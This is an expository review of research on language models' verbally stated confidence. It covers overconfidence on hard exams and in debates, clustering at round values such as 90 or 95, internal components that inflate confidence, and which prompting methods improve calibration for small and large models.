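In *HLE-Verified* (2026), correcting the faulty items raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the whole exam from 40.4% to 48.2% and lowered its calibration error from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, accuracy rose from 19.0% to 48.9% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. Faulty items therefore explain only part of the measured overconfidence.

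Scale Labs and the exam's paper both treat high calibration errors as a sign that models hallucinate, or make up false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that calibration error and hallucination are different. A model that gave 0% confidence for every answer would have a calibration error of 0 if all its answers were wrong, and the worst possible error if they were all correct, even though it would then never have hallucinated. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* includes miscalibration on this exam among the six tests in its index of risky behaviour, so a new model could score better on this part of the index just by answering more questions correctly.

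Rising accuracy is leaving less room for overconfidence on these questions. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, released in September 2026. Stated confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model with that accuracy can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured confidence without an answer key, which can contain mistakes and may have been in the models' training data. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, they paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy questions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each speech both models privately stated their chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100.

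Exactly one side can win each debate, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should add up to 100% and average 50%. If the average over all debaters is higher, the models are overconfident, whoever wins.

| Type of debate | Average after the opening | Average after the final speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
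| Against a copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their own chance of winning at 75% or more. If this keeps happening, the two models can't both be well calibrated. Prasad and Nguyen call it "a logical impossibility", but that isn't quite accurate, because both models can sincerely expect to win.

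The rise in confidence from round to round is harder to justify than the high starting point. Both sides grew more confident between the first statement and the last, even though each model had read its opponent's arguments in between. Reading those arguments should, on average, have left their combined confidence at 100%.

The models seem to have been estimating a probability rather than choosing a stake, even though the prompt called the number a bet and told them to think of it in dollars. When they were told in the third type of debate that their chance was exactly 50%, they stated 50.0% on average after the opening.

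Prasad and Nguyen found no link between overconfidence and model size, benchmark performance or whether a model was a reasoning model. The evidence on size is weak because they tested only ten models, from several families, and most have no published size. A 14B model was the most confident at the start, at 79.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least, at 65.4%. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which human college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The humans' estimates varied far more from one debate to another, with a standard deviation of 35 points against 8 for the models.

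The debates are hard in a different way from the exam. Debaters need to consider how good the other side's case might be, but they don't need expert knowledge to know that each side has a 50% chance of winning an evenly matched debate.

### The same model on easy and hard questions

Comparing one model's results on different tests shows most directly how much difficulty affects calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% right on ConfidenceBench and was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.069. On Humanity's Last Exam it got 34% right and had a calibration error of 46. The tests used different error measures and prompts, but neither difference is likely to explain such a large gap.

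Two studies from late 2026 show an even larger contrast for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the easy test, from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), each model gave 102 answers to one- or two-step questions about pictures of charts and tables.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
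| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, and four of the other five models were underconfident. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly overconfident. It misread about a third of the charts in the one-step questions, which the other models all answered correctly.

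In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state its chance for each one (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model then spent up to three weeks on them, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or were badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean.

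| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model solved nine open research problems, compared with the 54 or so expected from its stated chances of success. Those chances averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% for every problem.

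The way the problems were chosen probably widened this gap. Any forecaster's estimates contain some error, so a list of the problems with the highest estimates will include many whose chances the forecaster overrated. The gap might have been smaller if someone else had picked the problems and the model could also have stated chances below 50%.

Its stated chances were still somewhat useful for choosing which problems to work on. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with a stated chance of 75% or more included four of the nine successes. But with so few successes, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.10, and some of the solved problems were closely related, so the true value could be much closer to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

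Models have more room to be overconfident on harder questions. At 97% accuracy, average confidence can be at most 3 points too high, while at 10% accuracy it can be 90 points too high. But models also differ on the same questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a calibration error of 51 on Humanity's Last Exam, while another model on Scale Labs' leaderboard has an error of 20, even though both get about 46% of the questions right.

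## Why do stated confidences cluster at values such as 80, 90 and 95?

Most stated confidences are multiples of five, and most are near the top of the scale. Imitation of human writing probably explains the round numbers, but it doesn't explain well why the confidences are so high. Larger models' stated confidences don't reliably cluster less than those of smaller models.

Xiong and colleagues described the pattern in 2023. Their models mostly stated between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, which they compared to the way people talk about confidence. Dai and Wang measured the clustering in six newer models, using 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 from GSM8K and all 817 from TruthfulQA. Their prompt asked for a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). These are averages over the three sets:

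| Model | Most common value | Share of replies with that value | Share with the three most common values | Distinct values | Accuracy at the most common value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% |
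| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% |

Between 89% and 97% of each model's confidences were multiples of five. Each model's most common value was 10 to 29 points too high.

### Scales with fewer steps

Dai and Wang then changed the scale to see whether the clustering would change with it. To compare scales, they used meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They first converted every scale to run from 0 to 1, so that 15 out of 20 became 0.75. They then counted a confidence as high if it was above a threshold, either 0.9 or 0.95, and calculated

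R = share of right answers with high confidence

W = share of wrong answers with high confidence

meta-d′ = z(R) − z(W)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1. If the model becomes more confident about everything, the shares might rise to 98% and 84%, but meta-d′ stays at about 1 because z(98%) is about 2. The measure is meant to be unaffected by overall confidence. A value of 0 means that high confidence is equally common among right and wrong answers.

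Dai and Wang ran the comparison on a seventh model too, Llama 3 8B:

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
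| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The 0–20 scale performed best for every model. For GPT-5.2, it beat the 0–100 scale by 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). It still did better when Dai and Wang made the models' output more random, and when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.2.

Models state almost nothing but multiples of five on a 0–100 scale, so they probably treat it as a scale with 21 steps. A 0–20 scale also has 21 steps, so it loses very little detail, but its round numbers are further apart. On this scale 15 means 75% and 20 means 100%, so a model has to state 17 or 18 to express 85% or 90%. On MMLU, 94% of GPT-5.2's stated confidences were multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, compared with 61% on the 0–20 scale. Scales with fewer steps are too coarse. On a 0–5 scale, for example, the only values from 80%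 upwards are 4 and 5.

The advantage of the 0–20 scale should be treated as provisional because the threshold doesn't treat the scales equally. On 0–5 and 0–10, only the top value is above 0.9 of the maximum, while on 0–20 both 19 and 20 are, and on 0–100 everything from 91 is. Part of the difference in meta-d′ may therefore come from where the threshold falls among the values a model states most often. AUROC doesn't need a threshold, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale.

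The improvement in calibration also depends on how answers are grouped to calculate ECE. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's ECE is 0.028 lower on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale when answers are split into ten confidence ranges of equal width, but only 0.003 lower when they are split into ten groups with equal numbers of answers.

Some of the paper's figures also contradict each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 66% of MMLU questions and got 83% of those right, while its overall accuracy was 82%, so about 62% of its wrong answers must have had a stated confidence of 100%. Right answers can at best tie with these on confidence, which limits AUROC to about 0.59. The same calculation gives a limit of about 0.64 on each of the other two sets, but the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.79. The clustering agrees with other studies, but the results on how well confidence separates right from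 wrong answers need confirmation.

### Higher minimums and irregular ranges

In another experiment, Dai and Wang kept 100 as the maximum but raised the minimum to 20, 40 or 60, and told the models that the minimum meant no confidence. On a 60–100 scale, a model should express 80% confidence as 92.

Raising the scale's minimum from 0 to 20 made little difference, but raising it to 60 reduced meta-d′ for every model, from 1.84 to 1.38 for GPT-5.2 and from 1.22 to 0.85 for Qwen3-30B. The models' confidences clustered even closer to the top instead of spreading across the new range. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's confidences spanned about 12 points. Correct rescaling would have reduced that span to about 5 points on the 60–100 scale, but it fell to about 3.

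Irregular scales such as 0–73, 14–86 and 7–79 weakened the models' preference for multiples of five but did not remove it. Only about a fifth of the whole numbers on these scales are multiples of five, but they made up 69% to 83% of the models' stated confidences. On a 3–38 scale, they still made up 58% to 68%, though 9% of GPT-5.2's replies and 21% of Qwen3-30B's were clearly outside that range.

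Dai and Wang also tried a 0–97 scale, which differs from the usual one mainly in leaving out 100. Meta-d′ fell by 0.04 or 0.05 in all six models, which they take as a sign that models are especially likely to answer 100. A drop that small could be chance in any one model, but it is less likely to be chance in all six.

### Imitation of human writing

Models learn from text written by people, who also prefer round numbers. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted the percentages in part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. They found peaks at multiples of five and ten, with spikes at 50%, 95% and 100%. Computer code and phrases such as "100% organic" and "95% confidence interval" may account for some of these spikes. A model trained to predict such text would learn that percentages are usually round numbers. That would also explain why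 models still favor round numbers on a scale such as 3–38, where those numbers have no special meaning.

Zhou and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm 90% sure it's…" to trivia questions and let GPT-3 complete the answer, rather than asking it for its confidence. With that phrase, GPT-3 was right only 57% of the time on one question set. Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase contained a number between 70% and 90%, and it dropped at 100%.

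They suggest that the drop comes from the way people use "100%". In a sample of 100 uses from question-and-answer posts, 44 were negated, as in "not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty. GPT-3 therefore seems to have responded to these numbers more as figures of speech than as probabilities. But the experiment doesn't show how a model picks a number for its own confidence.

Dai and Wang looked for more direct evidence in the token probabilities of two open models. Just before stating its confidence, Llama 4 Maverick gave multiples of five 92% of the probability on the 0–100 scale and 67% on the 0–20 scale. These probabilities closely matched how often the model stated multiples of five, with a correlation of 0.93. Dai and Wang consider this consistent with a preference learned from training text. But a model writes tokens to which it assigns high probability, so the probabilities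 would match the stated values wherever the preference came from.

Imitation also doesn't easily explain why the numbers are high. If models copied the most frequent percentages, they would often state 50%. *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity* counted every confidence that Llama 2 70B stated on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and only nine of the 4,928 were 50%.

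### Components that push confidence up

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks inside language models for the cause of high stated confidence. It tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on three sets of factual questions (PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen). Each model answered a question and then, in a separate step, stated its confidence from 0 to 99. Just before the model wrote the number, the researchers measured how strongly it favoured six high values, such as 85 and 90, over six low ones, such as 10 and 15.

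They then took questions that the model had answered wrongly and repeated the second step with the correct answer in place of the model's own. In many cases, the leaning towards high values fell sharply. They compared the model's internal activity when it was given each answer and traced the difference to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers of the network. On two of the question sets, removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning.

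A further test on Qwen2.5-3B suggests that replacing the model's answer lowers its confidence largely regardless of whether the new answer is correct. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) or "board game" (nonsensical). Across many such questions, all three kinds of replacement lowered the model's leaning towards high confidence by similar amounts, and largely through the same components. These components seem to raise the model's confidence in whatever it has just answered, right or wrong.

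The researchers then weakened the effect of the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. This table shows ECE before the intervention and at the strength that worked best:

| Model | PopQA | MMLU | NQOpen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.551 → 0.103 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.570 → 0.020 | 0.171 → 0.074 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.647 → 0.068 | not tested | 0.626 → 0.109 |

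These are best cases, because the researchers chose the intervention's strength using the same questions. Platt scaling, which needs no access to the model's internals, achieved a lower ECE than the intervention in all four comparisons. But the intervention shows that these components cause much of the overconfidence. The check on Qwen2.5-7B found a similar group of components. Before the intervention, that model was worse calibrated than the 3B model.

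Lower confidence isn't necessarily more informative. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but increased the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both strengths, so the higher strength probably made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The study explains only some of the model's errors. For some wrong answers, inserting the correct answer raised confidence instead of lowering it, and in those cases a completely different set of components mattered most. The study also doesn't explain why the numbers are round, because nearly all the high and low values it compared were multiples of five.

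*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studied stated confidence by changing or blocking models' internal activity, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. It found that models assess an answer automatically while producing it, store the result just after the answer, and retrieve it when asked for their confidence. The stored information predicted the stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did, which suggests that the model evaluates more than how fluent its answer is.

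Both accounts could be right. A model might make a real assessment of its answer while other components raise the number it states. An inaccurate assessment can also affect the stated confidence. Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so model size is unlikely to fully explain their different conclusions.

### What clustering costs in practice

Suppose a model states only 90%, 95% or 100%, and a program accepts every answer at or above some threshold. Whatever threshold we choose, the program can accept only three different sets of answers, apart from accepting nothing:

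- all the answers
- those with a confidence of 95% or 100%
- those with a confidence of 100%

A threshold of 91% accepts exactly the same answers as one of 95%. Recalibration doesn't help, because tied answers stay tied.

When stated confidences cluster, a team may be unable to set a threshold that selects as many answers as it has time to check. On 1,221 common-sense questions, Llama 2 70B stated 80% confidence on 955 and 70% on 221. Only 40 answers (3%) fall below 70%, but 261 (21%) fall below 80%, so a team with time to check 10% can't choose a threshold that selects that share.

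Clustering at 100% is worse, because users cannot exclude the wrong answers in that cluster by raising their confidence threshold. In Dai and Wang's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68% of questions, and 21% of those answers were wrong.

### Does clustering fade with size?

In Llama 2, clustering was strongest in the largest model. Adding up the counts over all four question sets gives:

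| Model | Share of replies stating 80% | Share with the three most common values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68% | 97% |

Newer families show a slight trend in the other direction, with larger models clustering less. Dai and Wang's models include a larger and a smaller model from each of two families, and in both families the larger one used four more distinct values. The three most common values covered 78% of replies for Llama 4 Maverick (400B parameters) and 82% for Llama 4 Scout (109B). For Qwen3, they covered 89% at 235B and 90% at 30B. The differences between the two families are larger than those within them. Switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale helped the smaller and larger models by similar amounts, except that Llama 4 Scout gained less than the others.

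In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues show how often the models with the best and worst Brier scores stated each level of confidence. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score, used the whole scale, and its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, and nearly all of its stated confidences were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The test probably encouraged the lower cluster, because it included questions with unknowable answers and its prompt gave 25 as the value for a random guess. But Claude Opus 4.6 received the same prompt and questions, so they can't fully explain why Flash-Lite used so little of the scale between the clusters.

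The difference between Flash-Lite and Opus may not be due to size. Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and Opus is one of Anthropic's largest, but the two come from different companies, which don't publish their sizes. Google's larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also clustered more than any other model in Dai and Wang's study. And small models don't always cluster heavily. In Burleigh's test on school assessments, GPT-5.4 nano used the most distinct values. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher AUROC, though, so using more values doesn't by itself make a model's confidence more informative.

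## Which ways of asking help small models, and which help large ones?

Small models gain most from a simple change of wording, such as asking for the probability that the answer is correct. Large models gain more from longer prompts that include worked examples, combine several instructions or ask for more than one guess. The main evidence comes from models released in 2024, though at least one newer 4B model also benefits from a demanding prompt. At every size, prompts usually improve calibration more than error detection.

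### The main prompts

The table shows how a model might reply to "What is the capital of Australia?" under six kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Possible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | An answer and the model's confidence in it | Canberra, 95% |
| Probability wording | An answer and the probability that it is correct | Canberra, 0.9 |
| Several guesses | The two or four best guesses, each with a probability | Canberra 0.8, Sydney 0.15 |
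| Worked examples | An answer and a confidence, after some sample questions with both filled in | Canberra, 88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | An analysis, then an answer and a confidence | Sydney is larger, but Parliament sits in Canberra. Canberra, 95% |
| Fresh session | In a new conversation, how likely "Canberra" is to be correct | 90% |

When a model gives several guesses, the one with the highest probability counts as its answer. Asking for several guesses is based on psychology experiments that found people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. The fresh session is also based on human behaviour, since people often spot mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own.

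Xiong and colleagues also tried a variant of step-by-step reasoning in which the model states a confidence for every step. They multiplied these confidences to get the confidence in the answer. Five steps at 95% each give 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the method lowers the final figure even when the model states high confidence in each step.

### Simple prompts for small models, combined prompts for large ones

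Yang and colleagues tested 17 prompts on 11 models and 10 sets of questions. The questions covered science, trivia, common sense, logic, general knowledge and popular misconceptions. Average accuracy ranged from about 50% on the hardest set to 90% on the easiest.

Their small group is Gemma 1.1 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B. The large group has four open models of 32B to 110B parameters, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. They left the smallest model, Gemma 1.1 2B, out of the prompt comparison because its stated confidence was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

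Seven of the prompts come from Tian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, some with small changes. Yang and colleagues wrote the other ten, starting from a basic request for a percentage and changing parts of it:

- the scale, which could be percentages, decimals, letters or phrases
- the wording, which could ask for a "confidence score" or for the probability that the answer is correct
- a longer explanation, telling the model to consider the difficulty of the task and what it knows
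- one or five worked examples.

A final prompt, "combo", combines the probability wording, the longer explanation and five examples, and asks for a "best guess" instead of an answer. The probabilities in the examples cover most of the scale. In one, an answer about silk production has a probability of 0.89. In another, the wrong answer "the lack of magnetic poles" for why the Moon has no weather has a probability of 0.08.

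For the small models, the probability wording improved stated confidence the most. Giving worked examples, asking for several guesses and combining methods made it significantly worse. For the large models, the combined prompt worked best, and giving worked examples and asking for several guesses helped more than simple changes did. With the combined prompt, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

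The error for any one model on one task is likely to be larger than 7 points, because Yang and colleagues pooled answers from different models and question sets before calculating ECE. If one model is right on 80% of its "90%" answers and another on 100%, the pooled group looks perfectly calibrated. Pooling can hide errors this way but can't create them, so the average error for a single model on a single question set must be at least 7 points.

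Copying is a particular risk with worked examples. Gemma 1.1 2B often repeated a confidence from one of the examples instead of stating its own. Yang and colleagues removed these replies for every model, so copying doesn't explain why examples hurt the 7B and 8B models. They suggest small models benefit more from simple prompts, but didn't test why. The small models may have been worse at following long instructions.

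The study also provides little evidence about error detection, because it doesn't report AUROC. The combined prompt did slightly increase resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards giving different confidences to right and wrong answers. With this prompt, GPT-4o's confidence clearly differed between right and wrong answers.

### How much do several guesses help?

Tian and colleagues tested the several-guesses prompt on five large chat models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list, and another model judged whether each answer matched the official one.

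As a comparison, they asked each question ten times and took the frequency of the most common answer, the measure that Wei and colleagues later used on SimpleQA. The table gives the ECE on SciQ:

| Model | Frequency over ten replies | Stated, one guess | Stated, two guesses | Stated, four guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
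| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 |

Each extra guess reduced the ECE of all five models. Even with a single guess, stated confidence had a lower ECE than answer frequency in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence also needs only one reply, instead of the ten needed to measure answer frequency.

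Claude 1 and Llama 2 70B did less well. With one guess, Claude 1's stated confidence had a higher ECE than its answer frequency on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. With four guesses, its ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.372, compared with about 0.2 for the two GPT models. Llama 2 70B's stated confidence had a lower ECE than its answer frequency on all three sets, but on trivia and science it was less useful for choosing which questions to answer.

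Tian and colleagues measured this by averaging a model's accuracy on the questions it is most confident about over all possible cut-offs. Unlike AUROC, this measure also depends on overall accuracy. On SciQ, Llama 2 70B scored 0.707 with answer frequency and between 0.648 and 0.667 with stated confidence. Claude 1 was released at about the same time as GPT-4, and Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, so being large and recent wasn't enough to make a model good at stating its confidence.

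Asking for extra guesses helps mainly by lowering confidence overall. For GPT-3.5 on SciQ, the measure of how well confidence identifies which questions to answer barely changed, from 0.744 with one guess to 0.763 with four. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE advantage of four guesses from 0.169 to 0.033, with an ECE of 0.084 for one guess and 0.051 for four after scaling. The prompt is therefore most useful when there are no questions with known answers for fitting a correction.

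Asking for the confidence in a second message made GPT-3.5's calibration worse. With one guess, its ECE on SciQ rose from 0.234 to 0.340, and reasoning step by step before the guess lowered this only to 0.323. With four guesses, the two-message version had an ECE of 0.130, twice that of the single-message version.

### Better answers or lower confidence?

Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using five of their question sets, which covered arithmetic, dates, multi-step general knowledge, law and business ethics. The prompts were the plain request, step-by-step reasoning, a confidence for every step, several guesses and the fresh session. They conclude that the other four improve calibration over the plain request, but less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and that no prompt is best in every case. Asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5, and the fresh session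 gave the most consistent gains for GPT-4.

The published GPT-3.5 results, averaged over the five sets, show that prompts can reduce ECE in very different ways. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is an upper limit on average confidence.

| Prompt for GPT-3.5 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Upper limit on average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 50.7% | 0.414 | 0.576 | 92% |
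| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.8% | 0.244 | 0.554 | 91% |
| Confidence for every step | 63.9% | 0.238 | 0.600 | 88% |
| Several guesses | 45.3% | 0.178 | 0.652 | 63% |

Step-by-step reasoning improved the answers and lowered confidence only slightly. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 28% to 80%, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.10, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. On business ethics, however, reasoning lowered accuracy from 67% to 61%, and ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30.

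By contrast, asking for several guesses slightly reduced accuracy and lowered confidence a lot. Xiong and colleagues attribute the better calibration from all these prompts largely to higher accuracy, but that can't be right for this one. Another table in their paper gives it a higher ECE on two of the sets, which would raise its average ECE to 0.246 and the upper limit on its confidence to 70%, still far below the other prompts.

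Asking for step-by-step reasoning is better for users who want more correct answers, but asking for several guesses had the highest AUROC, so it would have worked better for users who wanted to know which answers to check.

### Do prompts help less as models improve?

Yang and colleagues found that large models benefit most from elaborate prompts, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as models improve. Both findings could hold, because Yang and colleagues count GPT-3.5 Turbo as a large model, and Xiong and colleagues did not compare all five prompts on a small model. Elaborate prompts could help models at GPT-3.5's level more than they help 7B models or models at GPT-4's level.

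The studies also tested different things. In the first study, the best prompt for large models uses worked examples and a longer explanation, and the second study included neither. Their baseline prompts differ too. Yang and colleagues found that the single-guess prompt from Tian and colleagues gave better calibration than the plain request from Xiong and colleagues, especially for large models. A weaker baseline leaves more room for a better prompt to improve calibration.

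Much of the shrinking benefit is probably due to lower starting error. With the plain request, GPT-4's ECE averaged 0.180 over the eight sets described earlier, so it couldn't have fallen by the 0.24 that several guesses achieved for GPT-3.5. Tian and colleagues' results show that the benefit also varied with starting error within GPT-4. On SciQ, its ECE started at 0.201 and fell by 0.145 with four guesses, almost as much as GPT-3.5's. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 had almost no overconfidence to remove, the same prompt raised its ECE from 0.024 to 0.041.

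Newer results also count against a general rule that better models gain less. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured ECE with and without step-by-step reasoning on seven sets of questions. Reasoning lowered the average from 0.418 to 0.298 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.233 to 0.107 for GPT-4. The two drops were about the same size, but GPT-4's was more than half of its original error.

Zhou and colleagues also found a large model that did worse when asked for several guesses. With five guesses, Llama 3 70B's average ECE rose from 0.122 to 0.186 and its AUROC fell from 0.565 to 0.541. The comparison prompt already used step-by-step reasoning, which had left little error to correct. They ran the model in a compressed 4-bit form, so the uncompressed model might behave differently.

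Starting error can't be the whole explanation, though, because small models start with large errors and elaborate prompts still hurt the ones that Yang and colleagues tested. A prompt seems to help only if the model can follow it and has an error that the prompt can correct.

### Newer models and full probability distributions

In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared three ways of asking on more recent models. With all three prompts, the model first reasons step by step. It then gives either a single answer with a confidence, two guesses with a probability each, or a full distribution, meaning every plausible answer with probabilities that add up to 1. On open questions, the full-distribution prompt also includes "None of the above" as an option, so that the model can assign some probability to answers it hasn't listed.

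They used three multiple-choice tests, two of them medical, and two sets of open questions. Each cell gives, in order, the results of asking for one answer, for two guesses and for a full distribution.

| Model | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, open questions | AUROC, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425, 0.393, 0.202 | 0.630, 0.570, 0.331 | 0.658, 0.655, 0.670 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.313, 0.302, 0.171 | 0.519, 0.477, 0.274 | 0.656, 0.645, 0.680 |
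| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.241, 0.195, 0.143 | 0.285, 0.242, 0.094 | 0.689, 0.707, 0.733 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263, 0.178, 0.136 | 0.277, 0.186, 0.100 | 0.648, 0.734, 0.760 |

Asking for two guesses helped the large models more than the small ones, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. On multiple choice, asking for a second guess lowered GPT-4.1's ECE by 0.085 but Qwen3-4B's by only 0.032, although Qwen3-4B started with the larger error.

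The full distribution helped every model in the table, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it helps smaller models most. This is true of the reduction in ECE measured in points, but as a share of the starting error it holds only for multiple choice, and only narrowly. On open questions, the distribution removed about 47% of the error for the two Qwen models and about 65% for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. On multiple choice, large models also gained more in AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It rose by 0.112 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.012 for Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B became much less overconfident.

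Even so, a 4B model from 2025 benefited from a prompt at least as demanding as those that hurt 7B and 8B models from 2024. Better instruction following in newer models could explain this. There still seems to be a lower limit on size, since Wang and colleagues left Llama 3.2 3B out of their prompt comparison because it failed so often to produce the required format.

Much of the improvement in calibration comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. Without this requirement, a model can give two competing answers probabilities that add up to 110%. When Wang and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-4B's ECE on multiple choice rose from 0.202 to 0.391, close to its result with two guesses. When they then divided each stated probability by the total, ECE fell to 0.145, though AUROC was lower than when the model made the probabilities add up to 1 itself. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites newer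 research in which the probabilities of listed answers often add up to more than 1 and overconfidence remains.

Wang and colleagues also tried another study's detailed instructions for the model to consider other approaches and list its uncertainties. They found no improvement, so a longer prompt wasn't what made the difference.

Asking for a distribution can overcorrect a model's confidence on easy questions. On MedQA, a medical exam on which DeepSeek-V3 got about 88% right, it raised that model's ECE from 0.029 to 0.096. On olympiad mathematics, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and raised its ECE from 0.239 to 0.305. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because a calculation usually leads to one result, so the model has no natural list of alternatives to weigh.

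### Worked examples and rewording in newer models

Worked examples still help small models little. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models three examples each, taken from the training questions for the same test. The table shows the Brier score without and with examples.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.272 → 0.280 | 0.044 → 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.246 → 0.272 | 0.046 → 0.043 |
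| GPT-oss-20B | 0.120 → 0.122 | 0.025 → 0.024 |

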